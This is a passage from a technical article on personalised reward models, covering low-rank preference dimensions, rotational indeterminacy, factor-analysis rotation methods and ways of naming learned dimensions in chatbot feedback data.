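| Source of the features | Ordinary reward model | Random directions | Principal components |
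|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B chatbot | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

Principal components did best in every case. With the Gemma 2B features, though, random directions achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement that principal components made over the ordinary reward model. Much of that improvement must therefore have come from the five extra comparisons, which the ordinary model did not receive.

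### Choosing the number of dimensions

As with latent classes, fit alone can't show how many dimensions to use. For survey questions, a standard method is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965. It uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, each of which measures the variance of one principal component. If ten questions were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 in a very large sample. With only 100 respondents, chance correlations typically raise the largest to about 1.5 or 1.6.

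Parallel analysis allows for this by generating many random datasets of the same size and averaging their eigenvalues. The analyst keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue exceeds the corresponding random average. Suppose the first three eigenvalues in a survey are 3.1, 1.7 and 1.1, and the random averages are 1.5, 1.4 and 1.2. She would keep two dimensions, while the popular rule of keeping every eigenvalue above 1 would keep at least three.

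This doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because most raters judge different answers and there is no complete table of ratings to correlate. An analyst could adapt the idea by shuffling the comparisons among raters and refitting the model. If personal weights improve the fit as much on the shuffled data as on the real data, the improvement is probably noise.

Researchers usually choose the number of dimensions by comparing held-out accuracy. Bose and colleagues chose between 2 and 50 dimensions this way. When Eldagla and colleagues refitted LoRe to Community Alignment with the corrected code, it was only 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the original reward model with one dimension, but 3.2 points less accurate with five or more. LoRe reproduced 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, so the extra dimensions had mostly overfitted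 the training data.

Small differences in held-out accuracy can also be misleading. Before comparing settings for their method, Eldagla and colleagues found that changing only the random starting point shifted its accuracy by about three percentage points. The settings differed by only about a tenth of a point, so they gave every run the same starting point. Without this precaution, an analyst could easily choose a number of dimensions that scored best only because of its starting point.

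### Separating shared and personal weights

A low-rank model can predict well even if its personal weights are useless, because the dimensions themselves may capture what everyone likes. To measure the two contributions separately, Eldagla and colleagues split each rater's weights into a part shared by everybody and a personal part:

$$r_u(y) = e(y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here the columns of $V$ are the learned dimensions, $\bar w$ holds the shared weights, and $\delta_u$ is how rater $u$'s weights differ from them. Fitting shrinks both $\bar w$ and $\delta_u$ by penalising large values. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves an ordinary reward model with one set of weights, and any loss of accuracy shows how much the personal differences contributed.

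These weights can be negative, unlike LoRe's, so one dimension can represent both a rater who likes long answers and one who dislikes them. LoRe needs two opposing dimensions to do this.

A method may find no personal preferences because it can't detect them, so the researchers first tested it on simulated raters whose preferences they knew. They created 60 raters with different likes and dislikes across ten concepts, and had them judge pairs drawn from the same 1,200 answers. The raters disagreed on 37% of the pairs. In one run, a single set of weights for everybody predicted 52% of held-out choices, barely better than guessing, while the raters' own weights predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a rater's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another randomly chosen rater's.

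The same data confirmed the advantage of negative weights. With one dimension, the new method predicted 89.0% of choices and LoRe predicted 50.9%. LoRe needed two dimensions to reach 88.8%. The new method's accuracy stopped rising at four dimensions, although the simulated tastes involved ten concepts. Because some of the concepts overlapped, held-out accuracy showed how many dimensions helped with prediction, not how many concepts shaped the raters' tastes.

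In a second test, Eldagla and colleagues planted a disagreement in the real PRISM data. They removed any existing preference along one direction in the answers' features, then made one group of raters favour that direction and another oppose it. With 15 comparisons per rater, the method's accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. So the small amount of data per rater in PRISM is enough to detect a strong disagreement between two groups.

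On the unaltered data, the personal parts contributed almost nothing. The Community Alignment data covered 200 raters, with a median of 225 pairs each. The full model was about three percentage points more accurate than the original reward model, which scored 64.0%. Removing the personal parts lowered the full model's accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. In both Community Alignment and PRISM, raters' own weights predicted their choices no better than another rater's weights did.

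Removing the penalty on the personal parts made no detectable difference, so the penalty was not the reason personal weights did not help. Personal weights also did not help among the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs.

They also tried adding new raters, which low-rank models are supposed to make easy. They fitted the model to 140 people, froze the dimensions and the shared weights, and estimated a personal part for each of the other 60.

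| Pairs from each new rater | Shared weights only | Shared and personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Adding a personal part never made the new raters' choices easier to predict. With only a few pairs, that part seems to have fitted noise.

The shared tastes the model learned from PRISM improved predictions there but didn't carry over to Community Alignment. In a separate comparison, the shared part predicted 63.3% of held-out choices in PRISM, compared with 59.0% for the original reward model. With the same weights, it predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the original reward model. The two datasets have different raters, requests and chatbots, and any of these differences could be the cause.

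Eldagla and colleagues do not conclude that people have the same preferences. Even in the simulated data, their method matched only about half of the raters to their own planted tastes rather than to someone else's. The disagreement they planted in PRISM was also strong, and 15 comparisons might not reveal a weaker one. Community Alignment has more data, but a choice among four answers can supply three pairs, so 225 pairs may represent as few as 75 separate choices. The result is consistent with PRISM-X, in which personal training improved ratings only slightly more than pooled training did.

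The features are another possible cause. All of them came from one reward model, Skywork, which gives each answer the same score for every reader. Training a model to do this does little to preserve properties on which people disagree. The planted disagreement in PRISM can't rule this out, because the researchers planted it in the features themselves, so the features were certain to contain the information needed. In Barreto and colleagues' experiment, personal weights didn't help when applied to a pooled model's features, but they did when the model learned its features and the raters' weights together. Repeating that comparison on Community Alignment would show whether the features also limit predictions for real people.

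## Why learned dimensions have no unique axes

A low-rank reward model can predict choices well even though the choices don't determine what each of its dimensions stands for. In matrix form, rater $u$'s reward for an answer with features $e(y)$ is $e(y)^\top V w_u$, where $V$ holds the $K$ learned dimensions and $w_u$ the rater's weights. Take any $K \times K$ matrix $R$ that has an inverse, and replace $V$ with $VR$ and every $w_u$ with $R^{-1}w_u$. Since

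$$(VR)(R^{-1}w_u) = V w_u$$

every reward stays the same, and so does every predicted choice. Eldagla and colleagues give this proof for their own model and point out that its penalty on large weights doesn't help, because the penalty depends on the same products.

Suppose Gita cares only about accuracy, Hugo only about warmth, and Iris about both. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives one dimension that adds accuracy and warmth and another that subtracts accuracy from warmth (each divided by √2 to keep the scale).

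| Rater | Accuracy | Warmth | Accuracy plus warmth | Warmth minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Hugo | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Iris | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 | −0.14 |

An answer with an accuracy of 2 and a warmth of 1 has coordinates of 2.12 and −0.71 on the new axes. Iris values it at 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 on the old axes and at 0.99 × 2.12 + (−0.14) × (−0.71) = 2.2 on the new ones.

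An analyst who saw only the first pair of columns would report that some people want accuracy and others want warmth. An analyst who saw only the second pair would report that everybody values general quality but people like different styles. Collecting more choices can't show which description is right, because both give the same prediction for every pair of answers.

The matrix $R$ can also stretch the axes or change the angle between them. If the analyst keeps warmth as a dimension but replaces accuracy with the sum of accuracy and warmth, Gita's weights become 1 on the sum and −1 on warmth. She is indifferent to warmth, and the negative weight cancels the warmth in the sum. Even the sign of a weight can therefore depend on the other dimensions.

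A named basis doesn't have this problem, because the analyst measures the attributes before estimating the weights. As long as no attribute is an exact combination of the others, only one set of weights gives a particular set of rewards.

### What the choices do determine

If raters' tastes vary enough, their choices determine the space the dimensions span, meaning all the reward functions the model can build from them. In the example, these are all the weighted sums of accuracy and warmth. The choices also determine each rater's total reward, apart from its zero point and unit. Differences between raters don't depend on the axes either. Whichever axes the analyst uses, Gita values the answer described above 2 points more than an answer that scores zero on both attributes, and Hugo values it 1 point more.

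Comparing raters' lists of weights is less reliable. Gita's and Hugo's weights are at right angles in both halves of the table, which suggests that their tastes are unrelated. If the dimensions are instead the sum and warmth, their weights are (1, −1) and (0, 1), with a cosine of −0.71, which suggests that their tastes are largely opposed. The analyst can avoid this problem by having the model score the same answers for both raters and correlating the scores.

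Dividing weights into shared and personal parts, as Eldagla and colleagues do, adds another ambiguity. Moving the same amount from every rater's personal part to the shared part changes no prediction, so only the penalties determine the split. The move also doesn't change the difference between two raters' rewards.

### Choosing the simplest axes

Thurstone solved this by choosing the axes that gave the simplest description of the data, which he called simple structure. His basic rule was that every test should have a loading of zero on at least one factor. He added rules that call for more zeros to make the solution more stable. *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Browne, 2001) reports that rotating factors by hand could take weeks or months, but it let analysts use what they knew about the tests at every step.

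In 1958 the psychologist Henry Kaiser published varimax, which became the most popular way of rotating factors by computer. It keeps the axes at right angles and looks for the rotation that maximises

$$\sum_{k}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_{ik}^4-\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_{ik}^2\right)^2\right]$$

where $\lambda_{ik}$ is the loading of item $i$ on factor $k$ and $p$ is the number of items. The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one factor. It is high when a factor has a few large loadings and the rest are near zero.

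The same formula can be applied to raters' weights instead of loadings. For the three raters, the total is 0.34 with accuracy and warmth as the axes and 0.10 after the 45-degree turn. The axes with the highest total are only 3.5 degrees away from accuracy and warmth, because two of the three raters each care about only one of those qualities. If most raters valued both equally and the others wanted warmth at the expense of accuracy, varimax would return the axes turned by 45 degrees.

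Varimax assumes that the factors are uncorrelated, and it works best when each item reflects only one of them. Browne notes that varimax is less likely than an earlier method, quartimax, to produce a general factor that influences every item. An analyst who uses varimax on chatbot ratings is therefore less likely to find a dimension of general quality, even if there is one.

Oblique rotation lets the factors correlate. Thurstone preferred it for his analysis of boxes because tall boxes also tend to be wide. Similarly, raters who like sources may also tend to like caution. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, recommend oblique rotation in general because it gives much the same result as varimax when the factors are uncorrelated. But oblique rotation still relies on the loadings having a simple pattern.

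### When simple structure is a good guide

The simplest axes are convenient for the analyst, and under some conditions they are also the true ones. Each rater can be plotted as a point, with the rater's weights as coordinates. If the weights on each dimension follow independent normal distributions with the same spread, the points form a round cloud that looks the same however the analyst rotates the axes. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed that the normal distribution is the only one for which independent variables have this property. If the weights are independent but follow any other distribution, the shape of the cloud holds some information about the axes.

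Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, used this fact to explain why varimax often works. They proved that if the factors are independent and have heavier tails than a normal distribution, varimax recovers the true factors with enough data, apart from their order and signs. Kurtosis, the usual measure of tail weight, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution, so the factors need a kurtosis above 3.

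Any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time meets the statistical condition that varimax needs. For example, if 90% of raters are indifferent to humour and the rest are split equally between weights of +1 and −1, the kurtosis of the weights is 10. This connects the condition to Thurstone's preference for zeros.

Thurstone recommended plotting the factors in pairs and looking for streaks of points that radiate from the origin. Rotation can then align the axes with the streaks. He warned that a round scatter "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn", unless one finds an interpretation that seems right. Rohe and Zeng found clear streaks in data recording which words appeared in 300,000 *New York Times* articles.

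Raters' tastes may not form such streaks. Most people probably care at least a little about accuracy, and people who like one quality may also tend to like another. Estimation error could also blur the streaks when each person has made only a few choices. A developer should therefore look at the plots before trusting a rotation.

### Uncertainty about people's scores

Factor analysis has another indeterminacy, which remains after the analyst fixes the axes. In the model, each person's ratings depend on common factors and a unique error for every question, so there are always more unknowns per person than ratings. As Preacher and MacCallum explain, infinitely many sets of factor scores are consistent with the same model.

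The three statements that reflect a liking for caution have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Even if the analyst knows these loadings exactly, the best estimate of people's caution from their ratings correlates only 0.88 with the factor. Two sets of caution scores could both fit the model perfectly and have a correlation as low as 0.53 with each other. With ten times as many statements of the same quality, the lowest possible correlation between two such sets would be 0.94.

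Principal components don't have this problem because each is a weighted sum of the ratings. But according to *Factor Analysis* (2004), they don't exist apart from those ratings, so a different set of questions produces different components.

Low-rank reward models calculate an answer's position directly from its text, so once the axes are fixed, the position is fixed too. The raters' weights still have estimation error, which shrinks as each rater makes more choices, but more choices don't help fix the axes.

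### Boxes with known dimensions

Researchers have tested factor analysis on physical objects whose dimensions they already knew. In *Derivation of Theory by Means of Factor Analysis*, Armstrong (1967) invented an analyst called Tom Swift who has to classify 63 metal boxes. Swift takes 11 measurements of each box, all of which depend on five properties: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound.

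Swift extracts principal components, keeps those with eigenvalues above 1 and rotates them, keeping them at right angles to each other. He gets three dimensions, which he names compactness, intensity and shortness. They account for 90.7% of the variance but describe the boxes poorly. Shortness is length with the sign reversed, and compactness combines thickness, volume, weight and several other measurements. When Swift adds nine more measurements, such as hardness and melting point, he gets five dimensions, which he names impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

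Armstrong also tried keeping four dimensions with the original 11 measurements. This gave thickness, width, length and a mixture of density and cost, which is much closer to the truth. But he argued that Swift, who had no theory about the boxes, would have had no reason to prefer this solution. Armstrong cites a 1964 note by Overall for a list of earlier studies that used objects in this way, including boxes, bottles, balls and cups of coffee.

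Preacher and MacCallum blame Swift's choices rather than factor analysis. Armstrong had generated the boxes so that no box was thicker than it was wide or wider than it was long. This makes the dimensions correlated. In a simulation of 10,000 boxes, the correlation between thickness and width was 0.60. Swift nevertheless used a rotation that forced the dimensions to be uncorrelated.

A reanalysis of the problem used a reconstruction of Armstrong's data. Parallel analysis indicated four factors, and an oblique rotation produced thickness, width, length and a combination of density and cost. Measured width had a loading of 0.38 on the thickness dimension with four uncorrelated components, but only 0.03 with correlated factors. Density and cost per pound still shared a factor, partly because cost per pound was the only measurement of cost.

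Swift's most damaging choice was probably to keep only three dimensions. Rotation only changes the axes that describe the space an analyst has kept, so it can't restore a dimension she has discarded. Armstrong's four-dimensional version was much better even with the axes at right angles.

Thurstone had been more successful with a similar problem in the 1940s. He calculated 26 measurements from the height, length and width of 30 imaginary boxes, extracted three factors and rotated them by hand to recover the three dimensions. He had kept the right number of factors, allowed them to correlate, and known in advance which dimensions he was looking for.

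Browne's reanalysis shows how much that knowledge could matter. Only three of the 26 measurements reflect a single dimension, so the data lack the pattern that standard methods are designed to find. Varimax and direct quartimin, a common oblique method, gave the same wrong answer from all 100 random starting points.

Some less common methods found the right answer, but only from some starting points. Orthogonal infomax, for example, produced three different solutions and reached the right one in 15% of attempts. Five versions of these methods had a stable solution that matched the boxes, but in four of the five, another solution scored better for simplicity. Browne could recognise the matching solution only because he knew how Thurstone had made the data.

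Every method Browne tried solved the box problem when he gave less weight to measurements that reflect several dimensions. He then constructed another dataset in which the same weighting hid a simple pattern that ordinary varimax had found. Nobody knows the true dimensions of people's chatbot preferences, so a developer can't choose between methods by checking which one recovers them, as Browne did.

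### Constraints in reward models

Reward models often have constraints that rule out some or all of the alternative axes. The principal components in Decomposed Reward Models are at right angles to each other and ordered by variance. Together, these constraints fix the axes, apart from their signs, unless two components have equal variance. Right angles alone wouldn't be enough, because the axes could all be rotated together and stay at right angles.

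But this may fix the axes in unhelpful directions. Suppose accuracy and warmth vary by the same amount between answers and have a correlation of 0.1. The first component is then their sum and the second is their difference, like the turned axes in the table. Any positive correlation gives the same result.

LoRe's constraint rules out negative weights like Gita's −0.71, but it may still allow many sets of prototypes. A rater who is an 80–20 blend of prototypes with weights of +1 and −1 on length could equally be a 65–35 blend of prototypes with weights of +2 and −2. Both blends give length a weight of +0.6, so the choices don't determine how extreme the prototypes are.

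Another option is to favour sparse weights, so that each rater uses as few dimensions as possible. Eldagla and colleagues suggest encouraging sparsity in the learned features to make them easier to interpret. If the penalty is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, it is 3.40 for the three raters with accuracy and warmth as the axes, and 3.96 after the turn. It therefore favours the original axes, for much the same reason that varimax does.

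A rule that always returns definite axes will do so even when the raters form a round cloud. Other analysts who apply the rule to the same data will get the same axes, but the rule, rather than the raters' tastes, determines where those axes point. Without such a rule, a single column of $V$ means even less, because, as Eldagla and colleagues point out, its similarity to a concept such as fluency can take any value depending on the choice of $R$. When they need axes, they extract principal components from the differences between raters and then apply varimax.

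### Checking whether the dimensions replicate

An analyst can test the stability of learned dimensions by splitting the raters into two random halves and fitting the model to each half separately. The dimensions may come out in a different order or with opposite signs, so she first has to match them. She can then measure the similarity of a matched pair with the congruence coefficient

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \sum_i y_i^2}}$$

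where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the loadings of item $i$ in the two halves. A value of 1 means that the loadings are proportional. Psychologists commonly treat values above about 0.95 as showing that two factors are the same.

The two halves can have low congruence even when they agree about people's preferences. If one half yields axes for accuracy and warmth and the other yields the same axes turned by 45 degrees, the best matches have a congruence of only 0.71, even though both pairs of axes span the same space. The analyst should therefore also compare quantities that don't depend on the axes, such as the spaces themselves or the total rewards.

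To compare total rewards, Eldagla and colleagues split 941 raters from Community Alignment into two halves and learned the shared preference separately from each. Changing the axes doesn't affect this preference, because it is the product of the dimensions and the shared weights. The coefficients from the two halves still had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but the resulting scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92. On the second half's held-out pairs, the two learned preferences were almost equally accurate, at 67.0% and 67.2%.

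This probably happens because many of the 4,096 features overlap. If one feature counts words and another counts characters, shifting weight from one to the other has little effect on a model's scores. An analyst should therefore compare two versions' scores on the same answers as well as their coefficients.

Stopping training too early can also make a stable result look unstable. When Eldagla and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps from different random starting points, the shared preferences had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between runs, as if there were several solutions. After 10,000 steps, the average was 0.9999.

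A dimension that passes these checks is stable, but it can still be misleading. When Preacher and MacCallum repeated Swift's procedure on the reconstructed data, they got nearly the same three components as Armstrong had. Compactness, for example, had a loading of 0.95 on thickness, compared with 0.94 in the original.

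## Putting names to learned dimensions

A developer can't act on a learned dimension until somebody works out what it stands for. Many researchers therefore take a middle course between named and learned bases. They learn the dimensions from the data, describe each one in words, and then estimate people's weights on it as if they had chosen it in advance. This can turn up attributes that nobody would have thought to list, but each description is a guess at what the dimension represents and can be wrong.

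### Arrows on a map

Marketers used regression to name directions on their brand maps. Suppose an analyst has placed 20 soft drinks on a map with coordinates $x$ and $y$. She asks people how sweet each drink is and regresses the average ratings on the coordinates:

$$\text{sweetness} = 4 + 1.2x + 0.9y$$

She can draw this as an arrow that goes 1.2 units to the right for every 0.9 units up. If the equation explains most of the variation in the ratings, "sweetness" is a reasonable name for that direction. If it explains little, the map doesn't capture sweetness.

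She can then regress one person's liking for the drinks on the same coordinates. If his liking is $5 + 0.6x - 0.8y$, his arrow is at right angles to the sweetness arrow, because 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, and she can't use sweetness to predict what he likes. Rotating the map turns both arrows together, so she doesn't have to find the right axes first. But if the sweet drinks on sale are also the cheap ones, the arrows for sweetness and low price will nearly coincide, and she can't tell which of the two a person likes.

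### Hybrid choice models

Researchers in transport and economics name unobserved attitudes with hybrid choice models, which Ben-Akiva, McFadden and colleagues (2002) reviewed in *Hybrid Choice Models*. In a survey about nature reserves, for example, the attitude might be concern for the environment. Apart from random errors, a simple version has three equations:

$$L_u = a\,z_u, \qquad \text{answer}_u = c + \psi L_u, \qquad w_{uk} = \mu_k + \gamma_k L_u$$

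The attitude $L_u$ depends on known characteristics of the person, $z_u$, such as age. The attitude affects her answers to survey questions, such as whether she agrees that nature needs more protection, and shifts her weight on attribute $k$, such as the size of the reserve. The analyst names the attitude based on the survey questions and estimates all three equations together.

Studies of this kind often recommend changing the attitude, but Chorus and Kroesen (2014), in *On the (im-)possibility of deriving transport policy implications from hybrid choice models*, argue that the data don't support this. For example, if people who think well of public transport use it more, the researchers may propose a campaign to improve its image.

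One reason is that the attitude may not cause the choice. Someone who dislikes sitting near strangers may rate buses poorly and also drive to work. Using the bus can also change a person's opinion of it, and people tend to adjust their opinions to justify what they already do. Car users, for example, generally overestimate how long the same trip would take by public transport. Asking about attitudes before choices doesn't solve the problem, because respondents already have travel habits when they take the survey.

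The other reason is that researchers almost always measure each person's attitude only once. The data can show that people with a better opinion of buses use them more, but not that anyone would use them more if her opinion improved. Differences between people only sometimes predict how one person would change. They do when a taller child can reach a shelf, because a shorter child who grows to the same height will reach it too, but they may not for attitudes.

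Later researchers have largely accepted the objection and defended other uses of the models. Campbell and Sandorf (2020), in *The use of latent variable models in policy*, agree that a policy should not target the latent variable, but argue that the models can still explain why tastes differ and sometimes improve predictions. Chorus and Kroesen themselves accept scenario studies of how a population might change. Hess, Spitz and colleagues (2018) used a hybrid model this way to show how travel might change if attitudes changed, but noted that nobody knows how attitudes will develop.

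Even the benefit for prediction is uncertain. Vij and Walker (2016), in *How, when and why integrated choice and latent variable models*, are useful, found that an analyst can often replace a hybrid model with one that has no latent variables and fits the choices at least as well. Substituting the first equation into the third shows why:

$$w_{uk} = \mu_k + (\gamma_k a)\,z_u$$

The weights now depend directly on age and other characteristics. An ordinary mixed logit can estimate a separate coefficient for each characteristic and attribute, so it is at least as flexible as the hybrid model. A good fit to choices is therefore no evidence that the attitude exists or has the right name. That evidence has to come from the survey answers, and its strength depends on how closely they reflect the attitude. In Campbell and Sandorf's simulations, hybrid models were hard to estimate even when the researchers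 knew exactly how the data were generated.

### Describing how chatbot answers differ

Chatbot raters seldom fill in a questionnaire about each answer, so the names of the dimensions have to come from the text. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step method and applies it to seven datasets of comparisons, including PRISM and Community Alignment. It excludes requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

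The first step finds the ways in which pairs of answers differ. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the researchers subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each item by a few active features. Apart from a constant, it approximates the difference between answers A and B as

$$e(A) - e(B) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j$$

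Here $d_j$ is a direction that all pairs share, and $z_j$ is positive if A has more of feature $j$ and negative if B has more. On average, only four of the 32 values are nonzero. This sparsity restricts rotation much as Thurstone's simple structure does, because rotating the axes would usually make many more of the values nonzero.

In the second step, a language model reads five pairs of answers with large values of a feature and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". A second language model then receives the description and 300 pairs that the first model didn't use. It judges which answer in each pair fits the description better, and the researchers correlate its judgements with the feature's values. They discard the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant.

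The test is useful but lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33, including the features that failed. In a typical dataset, about 20 of the 32 features passed, compared with only about five when Movva and colleagues used principal components instead, so the sparse features were far easier to describe.

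The third step brings in the raters' choices, with a separate logistic regression for each feature:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Controlling for length keeps a feature such as "gives detailed explanations" from getting credit merely because detailed answers are longer. But the regression leaves out the other features, so $\beta_j$ can still suffer from omitted-variable bias.

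The researchers also used all the features together to predict people's choices, to find out how much of their preferences the features capture. They measured the predictions by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. On average, the features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement. The share of the reward model's improvement ranged from 93% on LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, to 30% on HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset.

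These figures show that a few sparse features contain most of the information in the embeddings, but not whether the descriptions of those features do, because the predictions used the numerical values $z_j$ rather than judgements based on the words. Community Alignment, where some raters explained their choices in writing, provides some support for the descriptions. In 60% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

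### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the answers in a pair, so people's choices could show whether they like it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts those choices.

The first two steps of the method don't use the raters' choices, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying raters. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction for starting conversations about values, but the models' answers vary in different ways. The answers from PRISM's many models vary mostly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engages with the request. Those from Community Alignment's single model vary more in topic, such as whether they discuss the environment or social justice.

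An accurately named preference can still be easy to misread. In Community Alignment, the feature for sustainability and eco-friendly options had an effect of −34%, which means that an answer with more of the feature than its rival had a predicted chance of winning 34 percentage points lower than an answer with less. A developer might conclude that the raters don't care about the environment, although 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

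The examples suggest a different explanation. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about web hosts that use renewable energy. Raters probably rejected these answers because sustainability had little to do with the request. The features come only from the answers, so the method can't represent whether a topic is relevant. A reward model trained on the same choices might learn to penalise sustainability even when somebody asks how to reduce their carbon emissions.

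The researchers based this explanation on reading examples and did not test it by collecting requests for which sustainability was relevant. But other effects also varied in size and sign with the setting. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena, and less likely in HH-RLHF. The same name can therefore describe a dimension accurately in every dataset even when the dimension's weight differs between them.

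### A personal weight on paragraphs

Naming the features also lets a developer choose which ones to personalise. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's weight varied between raters in Community Alignment. The weight on paragraphs over bulleted lists varied the most by far. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

The researchers then gave each rater a personal weight on this feature and kept the other weights the same for everyone. They estimated the personal weight from up to 16 of the rater's conversations, shrinking it towards the average as hierarchical Bayes does. With 16 conversations, AUC on the rater's other conversations rose by 1.1%. With fewer conversations, the gain was larger when they chose the conversations whose answers differed most in format.

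The improvement is small, but Eldagla and colleagues found none when they fitted personal weights on unnamed dimensions to the same dataset. The difference may arise because focusing on the feature that divides people most leaves only one number to estimate per person. The two studies also used different samples of raters and measures of accuracy, so their results aren't directly comparable. Whatever the size of the gain, a developer who personalises only the format of answers avoids telling people what they want to hear about politics.

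### Starting from words

Some methods start with the descriptions. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to propose principles that might explain the choices in a dataset, such as preferring answers that get to the point. It groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests the ones it kept and drops those that do badly. The aim is a short list, or "constitution", that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

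Here the written principles have to predict people's choices, which is a stricter test of a description than correlating it with a feature. But a language model would often agree with people even without any principles, because it already has preferences from training. The constitution's contribution is therefore only the agreement it adds beyond that baseline.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features or principles per dataset from each method. After controlling for length, 43 of the 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles were broader and did not capture the effect of sustainability in Community Alignment or LMArena users' tendency to reject refusals. When the researchers put both sets into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant, so each method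 found things the other had missed. The number of significant predictors doesn't show which set is more useful, and on one dataset the principles did better.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) connect descriptions to numbers and let people correct the result. A language model suggests reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 qualities, such as emotional depth and humour for films. The model then judges which of two films has more of each quality, and a Bradley-Terry model turns these judgements into scores. Finally, a regression of the scores on the films' embeddings finds a direction for each quality. The marketing analyst found the sweetness arrow the same way, but in two dimensions instead of 4,096.

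After a person chooses a film, the program shows what it has inferred, for example that she loves emotional depth. In one version of the experiment she can confirm or remove each inference, and in another she can move it along a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The program converts her edits into a set of weights $\bar\theta$ and estimates her final weights $\theta$ by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

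The last term pulls the estimate towards what she said, more strongly when $\mu$ is larger. The edits therefore count as evidence alongside her choices but don't override them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Everyone made 20 choices. The table shows the change in held-out accuracy in percentage points.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
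|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Confirming or removing inferences, compared with no edits | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Moving inferences along the scale, compared with no edits | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named dimensions also predicted choices at least as well as the same number of principal components, so making the dimensions readable didn't reduce accuracy. Editing helped most when the program had data on only a few choices.

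The one decrease, which was not statistically significant, came when people confirmed or removed inferences about films. They clearly preferred the edited summary of their tastes, although the edits hadn't improved the predictions. The researchers chose better settings for the accuracy test than for the summaries people saw, so the two results don't come from exactly the same model. Still, people's approval of a description is weak evidence that it predicts what they will choose.

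Nobody has yet tested the editing on chatbot answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues extracted 15 dimensions for such answers, including conciseness and clarity, but the dimensions overlapped more than those for films and accounted for only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 15% for films.

### Who writes the examples

Another way to name a direction is to compare it with directions for known concepts. To find a direction for fluency, Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of texts that differed in fluency, and subtracted the average embedding of the less fluent texts from that of the more fluent ones. The cosine between this direction and a learned preference measures how closely they align.

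The method was checked by giving two language models identical instructions for six concepts. If the concept alone determined the direction, the cosine between the two directions for each concept would be close to 1.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

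The average cosine between directions from the two models' texts was 0.67, or 0.85 when repetition was excluded. Random error doesn't explain the differences, because directions from two halves of the same model's texts had a typical cosine of about 0.95. The two directions for repetition were partly opposed, even though the researchers read both sets of texts and found them correct. One model might have illustrated repetition by reusing phrases and the other by restating a point in new words, but the researchers didn't establish the cause.

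The alignments Eldagla and colleagues wanted to interpret were tiny, with cosines of roughly 0.03 to 0.08, so it mattered which model wrote the examples. The learned preference seemed to favour diversity when one model had written them, but the alignment was indistinguishable from chance with the other model's examples. Eldagla and colleagues recommend averaging each concept's direction over several models, or at least reporting which model wrote the texts.

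### Testing a name

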